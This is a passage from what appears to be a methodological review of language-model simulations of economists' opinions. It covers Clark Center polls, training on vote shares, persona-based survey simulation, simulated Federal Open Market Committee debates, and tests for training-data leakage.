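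The results for individual statements are clearer. SSR made the answers more varied, but the added variety had little to do with what economists think. Gürdal and Torul averaged each model's SSR shares into an expected vote, rounded it and compared it with the economists' modal answer. The models matched on 28.5 to 38.3 percent of the statements, down from 45.2 to 64.6 percent with their ordinary votes. Some of that fall is due to the averaging, since an explanation split evenly between "agree" and "disagree" comes out as "uncertain". But the correlation with the economists' mean vote, which requires no rounding, also fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation with both methods, at 0.78 for ordinary votes and 0.57 for SSR.

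The SSR shares don't fit well with Gürdal and Torul's view that preference training hides the models' convictions, although they take the shares as support for it. If SSR had revealed hidden convictions, it should mainly have turned "agree" into "strongly agree" and "disagree" into "strongly disagree", leaving the two sides the same size. But the agreeing side shrank from 60.0 to 46.5 percent and the disagreeing side grew from 27.5 to 34.8 percent. Hidden conviction also can't explain why the reasons given for an "agree" vote would so often resemble a statement that disagrees.

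A noisy measure is a simpler explanation. Embeddings reflect a text's subject and vocabulary as well as its opinion, and Maier and colleagues noticed that statements that a person is very likely to buy something and that they are very unlikely to have similar embeddings. Arguments for and against a higher minimum wage also use most of the same words, so small differences in similarity decide the outcome. When *T* is 0.01, a difference of 0.01 in similarity multiplies the odds of one answer over another by 2.7.

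The reference statements are another weak point, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them and was also one of the 15 models tested. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this may favor Claude. Sonnet 4.6 did have the smallest average gap between its votes and its SSR positions (0.63 steps on the five-point scale), but two Gemini models matched the economists more often, so any advantage was probably modest. Claude may also have made its "strongly agree" statements sound like a language model's typical confident explanation. This would be more serious, because ordinary explanations would then look like strong agreement whatever the model's view.

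Many Clark Center panelists add a comment to their vote, so a researcher could test SSR directly by running it on the comments and checking whether it recovers the votes. If comments from economists who voted only "agree" also came out as "strongly agree", the strong agreement SSR finds in the models' answers would be a product of the method. Preference training may still partly explain why the models avoid "strongly agree".

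Even a perfect version of SSR would measure how ambiguous one text is, not how much economists disagree. Christopher Udry cast a single vote on democracy and growth, but SSR might well divide his hesitant comment among three answers.

### Training on vote shares

Training can attack the problem at its source by changing the token probabilities themselves. The researcher shows the model a question, compares its probabilities *q*ₖ with the real vote shares *p*ₖ, and adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

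*L* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

This is lowest when the probabilities equal the vote shares. Training on the modal answer *m* alone uses *L* = −ln *q*ₘ, which is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100 percent. Take the earlier example of 40 economists, of whom 5 percent strongly disagree, 20 percent disagree, 25 percent are uncertain, 37.5 percent agree and 12.5 percent strongly agree:

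| Model's probabilities | Loss against vote shares | Loss against modal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the economists' shares | 1.45 | 0.98 |
| 96% "agree", 1% for each other answer | 2.89 | 0.04 |

Training on the modal answer therefore rewards a model for ignoring the 25 economists who didn't choose it.

Suh and colleagues trained several base models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with separate answer shares for 22 groups of Americans, or about 70,000 distributions. Their loss differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant. They tested the models on 500 Pew questions about other topics and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For Llama 2 7B, training on the full shares reduced the average Wasserstein distance on the Pew questions from 0.173 to 0.106, while training on only the most common answer reduced it to 0.163. On the General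 Social Survey, training on the full shares reduced the distance from 0.206 to 0.121.

This improved results on unfamiliar questions, but randomly resampling the human respondents gives a distance of about 0.03, so more than half of the avoidable error remained. The chat version of the same model did almost as well as the base version on the Pew questions (0.109) but clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148).

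The choice of training loss can particularly affect how a model represents dissenters. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives the loss as Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ), which swaps the model's and the respondents' shares in Suh and colleagues' version. Suppose 5 percent of a panel strongly disagrees, and a model gives that answer no probability but gets the proportions among the other answers right. Its loss is infinite in Suh and colleagues' version but only 0.05 in the reversed one, which would barely penalize a model for dropping small minorities.

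Another option is to train on one respondent's answer at a time, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does with Qwen3 14B and demographic profiles. If the prompt is the same for everyone, the losses on individual answers add up to the cross-entropy against the vote shares, so the model should learn the same distribution. Suh and colleagues got nearly the same result (0.107) by repeating each question 100 times with answers in the observed proportions. With profiles, the model can also learn who gives which answer. But the Qwen3 model generates predictions at a temperature of 0.6, which makes rare answers rarer, so a temperature of 1 is better for counting dissenters.

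### Are 900 questions enough?

No study here trains a model on economists' vote shares, and the 885 Clark Center statements are few by the standards of this work. Suh and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since a random quarter of their data, equivalent to about 800 of their 3,229 questions, produced 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. But with 22 groups per question, that quarter contained some 17,500 distributions, roughly 20 times as many as the Clark Center can supply.

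The economists' shares are also noisier, because a Clark Center panel has about 40 respondents while a Pew survey has thousands. Statements from the same poll overlap, and the researcher has to reserve some polls for testing.

A few hundred statements should be plenty for a model to learn economists' general habits, such as how often they choose "strongly agree" or "uncertain", because those habits involve only a handful of numbers. Learning to predict which new statements will divide economists is much harder. Even on public opinion, more data improves predictions only slowly. Suh and colleagues estimated that lowering one model's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data.

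One could train a model on public surveys first and then on the economists. What models learned transferred well between two surveys of Americans, but economists read statements more literally than the public and often disagree with the public, so some of what a model learned from public surveys would be wrong for them. Training on the roughly 37,700 individual votes, with a profile of each economist, would provide more examples but no more statements. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trains small models on three public surveys and repeatedly halves the data, in one survey from 4.7 million answers down to eight. Repeating this with Clark Center votes would show whether accuracy on unseen polls was still rising once all the votes were used. The trained model should also have to outperform the untrained model's stated shares after a simple correction fitted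 to the same statements.

### Stable differences instead of noise

Real panelists' answers are connected from one question to the next, and most panelists would give the same answer if asked again. Accurate vote shares don't guarantee either property. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested simulated Americans for both, using three models and three political surveys. Personas with only demographic and political details followed the party line too closely. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

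Adding randomness weakens every correlation between answers, but it also makes each simulated economist inconsistent. Suppose 10 of 40 economists dissent on a statement. A researcher can reproduce that share by giving each simulated economist a 25 percent chance of dissenting, or by making 10 of them steady dissenters. If the researcher asks the question again, all 10 steady dissenters will dissent again, but only two or three of the 10 who dissented by chance will.

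Bang and colleagues measure this with

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

where the variance within people is how much one person's answers change on repetition. Noise raises the variance within people and leaves the variance between them where it was. With Qwen3.8 27B, the usual remedies (a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, and longer backstories) had only 33 to 59 percent of the reliability of real respondents whom researchers questioned twice, ten days apart. The real respondents switched sides on 8.1 percent of the questions, and the simulated ones on 15 to 18 percent.

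Latent-Predisposition Personas instead add lasting differences between people. Each persona receives a level of interest in politics, importance ratings for six broad values, and departures from its party's views, such as being noticeably more liberal than its party on taxes. Departures are common among personas with little interest in politics and absent among the most engaged. The researcher draws these traits at random once and keeps them for every question.

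Two further steps adjust the answers. Sharpening raises each persona's answer probabilities to a high power, so that the persona nearly always gives the same answer. Calibration then shifts the answers so that the totals match real survey results, overall or within each party, while mostly keeping the personas in the same order from most to least in favor.

In the survey with the ten-day repeat, Qwen's personas reached 95 percent of human reliability and switched sides on 7.4 percent of the questions. Bang and colleagues also compared the methods after adjusting each one to 90 percent of human reliability, so that random answers couldn't improve the score. The error in the correlations between questions was then 1.65 for the new personas and 2.15 for the best alternative, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The new personas had the lowest error with both models on all three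 surveys. Personas given irrelevant traits, such as hobbies, did much worse, so the improvement didn't come just from longer prompts.

Bang and colleagues couldn't sharpen the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading commercial model, because its interface didn't provide answer probabilities. The model's new personas had the lowest error when calibrated to overall results (2.47 against 3.91), but not when calibrated within each party (2.22 against 1.91).

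The main obstacle to using this method for economists is that its calibration step requires the real distribution of answers to each question. The method therefore can't predict how many economists will dissent from a new statement. A researcher could instead calibrate to the share of economists a model says would give each answer, but any error in those shares would carry over to the panel.

The traits would also need to change, since party affiliation is a poor starting point for a panel in which Gordon and Dahl found no liberal and conservative camps. More suitable traits might include willingness to dissent or avoid taking a side, which they found is consistently higher in some panelists than in others, as well as views on redistribution and on which kinds of evidence to trust. A researcher could set the size of these differences using the Clark Center's named votes, which show how strongly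 panelists' answers to different statements are correlated.

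## Simulated committees and panels from other professions

The simulated economists so far have mostly answered alone, as Clark Center panelists do. Committee members, by contrast, hear each other's arguments, bargain over a proposal and then have to defend a joint decision. Most committee simulations model the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which meets eight times a year to set the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Nineteen policymakers take part in its discussions, but only 12 vote: seven governors in Washington and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Not all of the policymakers are economists; Jerome Powell, who became chair in 2018, trained as a lawyer.

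### Disagreement that never reaches the vote

At an FOMC meeting, participants first describe how they see the economy and then say which policy they prefer. The chair then proposes a decision, and the members vote on it. According to Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2025), members talk privately in the week before a meeting and typically settle on the chair's proposal well before the vote. They report that formal dissents (votes against the decision) made up fewer than 6 percent of ballots between 1978 and 2023, though the history they cite for this figure dates from 2014, before that period ends.

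Gordon and Dahl's Chicago panelists also dissented in 6 percent of their responses, but the two figures aren't comparable. A Clark Center panelist who only half agrees can vote "uncertain", while an FOMC member who would have liked a slightly different interest rate usually votes with the majority. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues, 2024) explains that members dissent only if they feel very strongly that the decision is wrong. At a 2016 meeting, Governor Daniel Tarullo said he had abstained rather than dissented because the committee needed to "project an ability to agree".

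To find this hidden disagreement, Peskoff and colleagues had GPT-4 label the language in the committee's documents from 1994 to 2016 as hawkish, dovish or neutral. Hawks favor higher interest rates to control inflation, and doves favor lower ones to support the economy. They counted a document as containing dissent if it had at least one hawkish and one dovish label. By this rule, 82 percent of the full transcripts contained dissent, compared with 47 percent of the short public statements. When the statement contained no dissent, the transcript still did about 69 percent of the time.

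The 82 percent figure may well be too high. GPT-4 gave each speaker one label, and about 30 people spoke at a typical meeting, so a single wrong label could make a united committee look divided. If every speaker were hawkish and GPT-4 mislabeled each one as dovish 3 percent of the time, it would find dissent in 60 percent of meetings.

In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) tested whether hidden disagreement contains useful information. They applied an index of hidden dissent, which other researchers had trained on the language of formal dissents, to the minutes that the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting. When the index was high, economic growth tended to exceed what public data implied. Adding the index to a forecast based on 123 economic series reduced the forecast's error by 4.1 percent, a modest improvement that random noise in the minutes would be unlikely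 to produce. They also found that Reserve Bank presidents expressed the same amount of disagreement whether or not they had a vote that year.

However, a measure of disagreement based on how the minutes describe risks did not improve the forecast, and neither did scores from the transcripts. The index may therefore partly reflect how the minutes summarize a discussion, as well as how divided the members were.

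### The same opinions, with five dissenters or none

A simple rule shows how a committee vote can hide disagreement. Suppose member *i* would like an interest rate of *r*ᵢ, and votes against a proposal *p* only if

|*r*ᵢ − *p*| > *d*

where *d* is the largest gap the member will tolerate. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, a much expanded version of their 2025 draft, report the preferences of 12 simulated members before the meeting of April 2026. The average preferences run from 3.38 to 3.88 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points. If the chair proposes 3.62 percent, five members dissent when *d* is 0.20 points, two when it is 0.25, and none when it is 0.30. The spread of opinion is the same each time.

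If every preference were half as far from the proposal, halving *d* would leave the same members dissenting. A researcher who is free to choose *d* can therefore simulate the committee's dissent rate with almost any spread of opinion.

The number of dissents also depends on the proposal. In one experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a US president pressing the chair to propose a rate one percentage point lower. When the chair's proposal moved at least a quarter of the way towards that demand, between 8 and 11 of the other 11 members voted against it. These members didn't know about the pressure, so their own views hadn't changed.

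### How the simulations work

Researchers simulate the committee in much the same way each time. They give the language model a profile of the member, or type of member, it should play. The simulated members, or agents, read the same economic data and usually the Beige Book, the Fed's report on regional conditions. Each agent states the decision it prefers or expects, reads the others' arguments, sometimes over several rounds, and votes.

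The simulations differ mainly in whom they represent. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o mini to play five real members, along with an economist who draws up three options and a legal expert who reviews them. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses three composite members, created by grouping past members with similar traits, such as hawkishness and length of service. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) uses seven agents defined only by their outlook: two hawks, two doves and three neutrals. Kazinnik and Sinclair's 2026 version simulates all 12 voters, with profiles that include their recent speeches and policy leanings.

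All four studies scored the committee's decision, but only one compared the agents' votes with those of real members:

| Simulation | Meetings | Correct decisions | Compared with members' own votes? | Tested how often members dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 | 15 | No | No |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 | 31 | No | No |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 | 198 (direction only) | No | No, they set the rate to match the record |

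Predicting a committee's decision correctly is weak evidence that a simulation reproduces the spread of opinion, because the same interest rate can result from a vote of 12 to 0 or 7 to 5. Many of the decisions are also easy to guess. The Fed left rates unchanged at 144 of the 218 meetings in Kazinnik and Sinclair's test, so always predicting no change would have been right 66 percent of the time. Takano and colleagues made their test harder by choosing meetings where the decision differed from the ones before and after. Their agents predicted 31 of the 60 decisions correctly, including some of the rises and cuts, while always predicting no change would have been right 30 times.

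### Three composite members and a market forecast

Hou and colleagues simulated each meeting from 2023 and 2024 five times. Their best version was right about 15 of the 16 meetings (93.75 percent), and its one error was in the size of the change, not the direction. Two other versions got 14 right. This is a good record, but the agents had strong hints from the probabilities of a rise or cut implied by financial markets and from the Fed's "dot plot", an anonymous chart of where each policymaker expects interest rates to be at the end of coming years.

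The dot plot is one of the best public records of how much policymakers differ. Researchers could use it to check whether the simulated members' forecasts are as widely scattered as the real ones, but only if they don't give it to the agents.

Hou and colleagues also report that 90.2 percent of the agents' votes were correct, but they counted a vote as correct only if it matched the committee's decision. By this measure, every simulated dissent from a correctly predicted decision is an error, even if the dissent is realistic. A simulated committee would score highest if its members voted unanimously for the right decision every time.

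### Too much dissent, or too little

Seok and colleagues compared their agents with the real committee members over the eight meetings of 2018. Excluding Janet Yellen, who chaired only the first meeting, the agents voted the same way as their counterparts in 26 of 39 cases. Among the full-year members, the vice chair's agent matched most often, at 87.5 percent, assuming the published rates follow the order of the member list. Another agent matched only 37.5 percent of the time.

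The real members voted unanimously at all eight meetings, so wherever the simulated committee reached the right decision, any mismatch was a simulated dissent with no real counterpart. The two wrong decisions can account for at most ten of the 13 mismatches, so the simulated committee also split at meetings where it reached the right decision.

Seok and colleagues changed the voting procedure, which may explain why their agents appear to disagree too much. Each agent chose a favorite from three options, while real members accept or reject one proposal after hours of discussion. The simulated vote is therefore closer to a poll, and a researcher could test it as one by comparing the agents' choices with the preferences real members expressed in the meeting transcripts, which the Fed releases after five years.

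Kazinnik and Sinclair's 2025 draft had the opposite problem of too little dissent. In its simulation of the July 2025 meeting, members initially preferred rates from 4.20 to 4.62 percent but voted unanimously. At the real meeting, Governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman dissented in favor of a cut. The simulated Waller started with the lowest preferred rate, but in one run he warned that inflation might spiral. He dissented regularly, in 88 percent of runs, only when Kazinnik and Sinclair added political pressure and reduced the penalty for voting for lower rates.

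In the 2026 version, agents dissent only when their disagreement passes a threshold, which Kazinnik and Sinclair chose to reproduce the historical dissent rate of roughly 4 to 8 percent. A realistic rate is therefore no evidence that the simulation works. A better test would check whether the right members dissented at the right meetings, but they don't report this for the 218 historical meetings.

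Their results for 2026 are inconsistent about the simulated dissents. For the scenario in which Powell stays as chair and oil prices ease, the text reports 51 dissents in 30 simulated meetings, or 1.7 per meeting, mostly from doves. A table for the same scenario lists 22 dissents in 60 meetings, or 0.37 per meeting, all from hawks. The historical average is about 0.6 per meeting. At the real meeting of March 2026, the only dissenter, Stephen Miran, wanted a rate cut, which fits the text better than the table.

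The simulated members' disagreement before the April 2026 meeting also seems to have come mainly from their profiles, which already labeled them as hawkish, neutral or dovish. Nine of the 12 agents recommended the same rate in all ten runs. Most of the doves were near 3.4 percent, the neutral members at 3.62 and the hawks near 3.9, so the groups were about a quarter of a point apart.

Kazinnik and Sinclair come closest to testing the spread by comparing it with historical research on the committee in the 1970s. In a hypothetical downturn with high inflation, their simulated members' preferred rates covered a range of 0.45 points. The historical estimates for three meetings were 0.13, 0.31 and 1.00 points, so almost any simulated range would look normal beside them.

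### What debate did to disagreement

Takano and colleagues provide the clearest figures on debate, because they recorded the votes of their seven agents before and after it. They also ran a version in which the agents had no assigned outlook and did not debate. Each version produced 420 votes:

| Vote | No assigned outlook | Assigned outlook, before debate | Assigned outlook, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
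| Raise rates | 111 | 135 | 96 |
| Hold | 280 | 234 | 296 |
| Lower rates | 29 | 51 | 28 |

Giving the agents different outlooks made their votes more varied, but the debate then removed more variety than the outlooks had added. Of the 186 votes to raise or lower rates, 79 changed to "hold" during the debate, while only 17 of the 234 "hold" votes changed to anything else. The total number of "hold" votes therefore rose from 234 to 296, although Takano and colleagues conclude that debate reduced the agents' bias towards "hold".

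Variety fell, but the debate improved the decisions somewhat. The F1 score, which combines how many of the actual rises, holds and cuts the model found with how often its predictions were right, rose from 0.415 to 0.476.

The wording of the task may explain much of the convergence. Takano and colleagues asked each agent to predict what the Fed would do, then showed it the other agents' predictions. A sensible forecaster would give those predictions some weight even if she wanted a different decision, so the agents' forecasts could converge without any change in their policy preferences.

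Kazinnik and Sinclair's 2026 version builds some convergence into its formula for persuasion. Each member has a preferred rate μ and an uncertainty σ, which depends on the confidence *c* that the model reports, on a scale from 0 to 1:

σ = 0.25 × (1 − *c*)/*c* percentage points

Members treat an argument as a noisy signal about the right rate. If the signal points to a rate *s* and has a standard error of τ, the standard formula for combining the two gives

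new μ = μ + (*s* − μ) × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

If an argument points to a rate 0.20 points above a member's own and τ is 0.125 points, a member with a confidence of 0.8 will move up by 0.04 points, and one with a confidence of 0.5 by 0.16. Under this rule, no member can move away from an argument, though real people sometimes become more attached to their own position when they hear the case against it.

Removing either the discussion of the economy or the chair's opening summary raised dissent by roughly 40 percent, with no detectable effect on accuracy. With no discussion at all, the average error was 0.080 percentage points, slightly below the 0.083 for the full simulation. Because discussion made the members agree more, anyone using such a committee to learn how much experts disagree should record the members' views before they start talking.

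Debate doesn't always produce agreement, though. In Seok and colleagues' simulation of July 2018, nearly all the members initially favored raising rates, but after the discussion they split and the committee left rates unchanged. Seok and colleagues had told the agents to judge independently and said they could change their minds, which may have encouraged the split.

### Judges, finance chiefs and security experts

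Courts also suit these simulations because judges, like central bankers, deliberate before voting, but they publish their dissents more freely. Seok and colleagues describe an earlier project that simulated US Supreme Court justices voting on real cases. They considered its results less satisfying than those of current research and blamed the limited models of the time. Peskoff and colleagues note that dissent is common on some monetary policy committees outside the US, so those committees would also test simulated dissent better than the FOMC.

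In polls without deliberation, simulated finance chiefs showed much the same loss of spread as simulated economists when the model didn't have their past answers. Results for simulated security experts are mixed, so it's unclear whether their answers were too uniform.

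## Remembered polls and questions asked after training

Most of the polls and forecasts in these comparisons were public before developers trained the models, so a simulated panel may match the real one because the model already had access to the result. This problem, called leakage, can happen in three ways. The model may have memorized the vote itself, since the Clark Center publishes every panelist's answer by name. It may have memorized later inflation or unemployment figures, which makes its forecasts more accurate but can make them less like what forecasters expected at the time. Or it may find the vote or the outcome through a web search.

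### What remembered votes do to the spread

The effect on the spread depends on what the model remembers. If it remembers only that most economists agreed with a statement, nearly all the simulated panelists will agree too, leaving too few dissenters. If it remembers the vote shares, it could reproduce the exact split in the poll comparing AI with the internet, for example, yet have no way of estimating how divided economists would be over a new statement. A model that remembered how each economist voted could even make the right twins dissent.

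An average over all polls can hide the difference between remembered polls and others. Suppose a method reproduces remembered polls perfectly, with a dispersion ratio of 1, but has a ratio of 0.3 on all others. If it remembers half the polls in the test, its average ratio will be 0.65, which looks like a moderate success, but its ratio on next year's polls will be 0.3.

Remembered outcomes matter mainly for forecasting surveys. Hindsight could explain why the simulated American forecasters predicted the years of near-zero interest rates that surprised the real ones, though good forecasting could too. Hindsight would also tend to narrow the spread, because every persona draws on the same memory of what happened.

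### How much models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past economic statistics, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before October 2023, when the model's training data end, and by 0.26 points for later months. The error for GDP growth rose from 0.15 to 0.95 points.

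Telling GPT-4o to ignore what it remembered didn't help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2.5 percent. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of later ones. It was right for only 40 percent of quarters after its real training cutoff, but there were about five of those.

They also argue that nobody can measure a model's forecasting ability on periods covered by its training data. An accurate forecast may come from skill or memory, and an inaccurate one may be a forecasting error or a memory of what people believed at the time. The last possibility is a problem for simulated surveys, which aim to reproduce what people believed, because a model that repeats forecasters' mistakes from 2010 may have seen them in its training data.

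Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, test whether a model obeys instructions to ignore knowledge from after a given date. One of their prompts is dated May 2005 and contains the latest interest rate, growth and inflation figures, with an instruction to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt contains the same figures but gives the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same distribution of forecasts both times. They ran each prompt 100 times for 80 different dates, and all three models failed. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model might also fail because it reacts to the date itself, so a failure is a reason to suspect leakage but doesn't prove it.

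### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out what a test must satisfy if its results are to hold beyond the cases tested. For each poll *r*, let *t*ᵣ record whether the poll was in the training data, and let *ℓ*ᵣ be the model's error. The condition is

E[Σ (*q*(*t*ᵣ | chosen)/*q*(*t*ᵣ) − 1) × *ℓ*ᵣ] = 0

where the sum covers the polls in the test, *q*(*t*ᵣ) is the probability of *t*ᵣ, and *q*(*t*ᵣ | chosen) is its probability given that the researcher chose that poll. Suppose a poll had a 50 percent chance of being in the training data, but a 100 percent chance if the researcher chose it, because the researcher and the developer both took polls from the Clark Center's website. The ratio is then 2, and the condition fails.

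A researcher can meet the condition by using unpublished answers or a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) came out before the polls. Drawing a random sample from a known collection also works, but the result then applies only to that collection. The same limit applies to testing the whole collection. Gürdal and Torul tested nearly every suitable Clark Center statement, so their results fairly describe how 15 models answer those 885 statements but don't show how well the models would match the next poll.

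Leakage extends beyond famous statistics. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 word for word. When they told it not to use information from after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330. A model that can recite descriptions of obscure bills could plausibly have memorized the results of a widely reported poll of economists.

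### Are newer polls harder to match?

Gürdal and Torul first looked for signs of memory by testing whether the models did worse on newer polls. They measured error as the average number of steps between the 15 models' votes and the economists' modal answer. This error rose by 0.007 steps a year, or about a tenth of a step over the whole period. After they controlled for how much the economists' votes varied and how many were "uncertain", the yearly rise fell by about 74 percent, to 0.002 steps, and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that models fail on contested questions rather than recent ones.

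Even without controls, the trend across years was weak. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the year explained just 0.4 percent of the variation in error.

The link between controversy and error is also partly mechanical, because the modal answer represents economists less well when they are split. If 36 of 40 economists agree with a statement and four are uncertain, an economist chosen at random gives the modal answer 90 percent of the time. If 14 agree with another statement, 13 are uncertain and 13 disagree, that falls to 35 percent, and one economist switching from "agree" to "uncertain" would change the modal answer. Even a model with an excellent understanding of the profession would do worse on the second statement. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that their measure is hard to interpret when the modal answer leads only narrowly.

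The models rarely answer "uncertain", which probably adds to the effect. In the regression, their error rises by about 0.4 steps when the share of uncertain economists rises from 10 to 60 percent. A model that nearly always agrees or disagrees will miss by at least one step whenever "uncertain" is the modal answer, whether or not the poll was in its training data. Comparing the models' error on each statement with the economists' own average distance from the modal answer would remove most of the mechanical part of the effect.

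The year of a poll is a weak measure of leakage because most of the polls came out before any of the models' training data ended. Match rates fell most sharply in 2024 and 2025, when some models could no longer have seen the results, but a straight-line trend doesn't separate those years from the rest.

### A jump at the training cutoff

Gürdal and Torul's second test compares polls from just before and just after a model's training cutoff. If the model relies on remembered results, its error should jump at that date. This is a regression discontinuity design, which in its simplest form fits a separate line to the errors on each side of the cutoff:

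error = *a* + *b* × *d* + *after* × (*τ* + *c* × *d*)

Here *d* is the number of days from the cutoff, *after* is 1 for later polls and 0 for earlier ones, and *τ* is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. The gap measures the effect of training only if nothing else changes on that date. If economists faced harder questions from then on, the error would jump even if the model had memorized none of the earlier polls.

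Gürdal and Torul applied this to two older models, because the newest ones had too few polls after their cutoffs. They used polls from a year and a half on either side of each model's cutoff. Error jumped by 0.213 steps for Gemini 1.5 Pro (*p* = 0.028) and changed by −0.053 steps for Claude 3 Haiku (*p* = 0.664). They take the first result as consistent with reliance on memory. They say the second is consistent with an ability to handle new questions, though it doesn't prove it.

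The contrast between the two models is weaker than it looks. Claude's *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.12 steps, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.29 to +0.19. That interval doesn't rule out a jump nearly as large as Gemini's. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them isn't significant at the 5 percent level (*p* is about 0.09).

A jump could also occur even if the model remembered no votes. After the cutoff, a model lacks the news, speeches and research that economists read before voting, as well as the poll results. It might do badly on a question about a new tariff because its training data doesn't mention the tariff. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of automated trading, where a fall in performance can't by itself identify memorization because market conditions also change after the cutoff.

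Cutoffs are also less sharp than the design assumes. People keep writing about a poll for months after it appears, so a model may have seen much less about polls from the last few weeks before its cutoff than about older ones. This would make the jump at the cutoff more gradual and could hide it.

Gürdal and Torul also measured how closely each model's explanation repeated the wording of the question. For Claude, the similarity dropped significantly at the cutoff, which they interpreted as a sign of originality. But it's hard to see why a model would become more original about events it has never read about. The questions may instead have changed around that date, which would undermine the study's design.

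Even a clear result would apply only to two models that developers have since replaced several times. The test also can't measure spread, because it uses one vote per model and measures how far that vote is from the modal answer.

### Later forecasts and unpublished answers

Iadisernia and Camassa kept six of their 50 rounds of the ECB's survey, from the start of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, to test GPT-4o on data it hadn't been trained on. They give the model's cutoff as October 2023 in the text but October 2022 in the list of references. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also give October 2023, for a slightly earlier version. Both dates are before the first of the six rounds.

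However, the version of GPT-4o they used is dated 20 November 2024, after four of the six rounds. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that later stages of training, such as preference training, extend a model's knowledge. But outsiders can't check what a developer added, and Eliseev and Seleznev recommend relying on the release date because stated cutoffs are vague. By that stricter rule, only the two rounds from 2025 count as asked after training.

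The simulated panel remained reasonably accurate in the six later rounds. In eight comparisons of current-year and next-year forecasts, the simulated median had the smaller average error four times and the human median twice, with two ties. This is some evidence that the model's earlier accuracy didn't depend on remembered outcomes, although the prompt also supplied the human forecasters' previous medians. Iadisernia and Camassa don't report the spread for these rounds separately, but they could easily use their existing forecasts to check whether the simulated panel was as narrow when the outcomes couldn't have been in the model's training data.

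The finance chiefs' answers in *CFOs Meet LLMs* are less likely to have been in the model's training data because they were unpublished, and Duke's agreement with OpenAI bars the company from training on the data that Graham and colleagues submitted. The training data could still have included the survey's public quarterly reports, and it certainly covered what later happened to the economy.

To test for hindsight, Graham and colleagues looked at the survey from the first quarter of 2020, just before the pandemic caused the economy to collapse. They set the information cutoff at 14 February and left web search on. Neither the twins nor the real executives were gloomier than in the preceding quarters. Graham and colleagues call this an informal test, and it covers only one quarter. Many of the prompts also contained the executives' earlier, more optimistic scores. And a model might avoid hindsight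 about an event as obvious as the pandemic but still use it in answers about less dramatic quarters.

Public averages and later economic data don't show which executives were more optimistic than others, so remembering them would have done little to help the model reproduce the spread of opinion within each quarter. The twins' spread came mostly from the past answers in the prompt, which is a separate limitation.

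### A test the model can't have seen

The best safeguard is to use polls taken after the model's release. Gürdal and Torul's paper dates from March 2026, so all 15 of their models were available before the Clark Center polled economists in May 2026 on AI, jobs and education. Most of the vote on unemployment went to "uncertain", an answer that several of the models rarely give, so a match would be fairly impressive. Models released after the poll may have been trained on its results. Researchers should also use a fixed version of the model, ideally one they can download, because developers can change a commercial model without announcing it.

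Web search has to be off, because the model could otherwise easily look up the published votes. Telling it to ignore anything after a certain date isn't an adequate substitute.

Researchers should also register their predictions publicly before the results appear. This rules out leakage and stops them from trying several prompts or temperatures and reporting the one that fits best. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies the same principle to economic statistics by evaluating models' estimates in real time. Registering predictions is easy for the SPF and the CFO Survey, which repeat their questions every quarter. For Clark Center polls, researchers would need the statements in advance, but the organizers already send draft wording to panelists and could share it.

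For older polls, a researcher can test the model's memory directly by asking it to complete a statement from its first half, give the exact vote shares, or say how Richard Thaler voted. A correct, specific answer is strong evidence of leakage, especially if the vote was surprising, but a wrong answer proves little because a different prompt might have produced the right one. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead estimates how likely a prompt is to have been in the training data. A researcher could use such estimates to check whether a simulated panel matches the economists better on statements the model had probably seen.

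Rewording the statements is another check. If economists agreed that a policy would raise employment, the researcher can ask the model whether it would lower employment. A model that still agrees may be repeating a remembered result or just tending to agree with whatever it reads. Rewording can't remove the memory, though. Lopez-Lira and colleagues deleted the names, numbers, places and dates from companies' earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Economists also respond to exact wording, so a heavily reworded statement is no longer the one they voted on.

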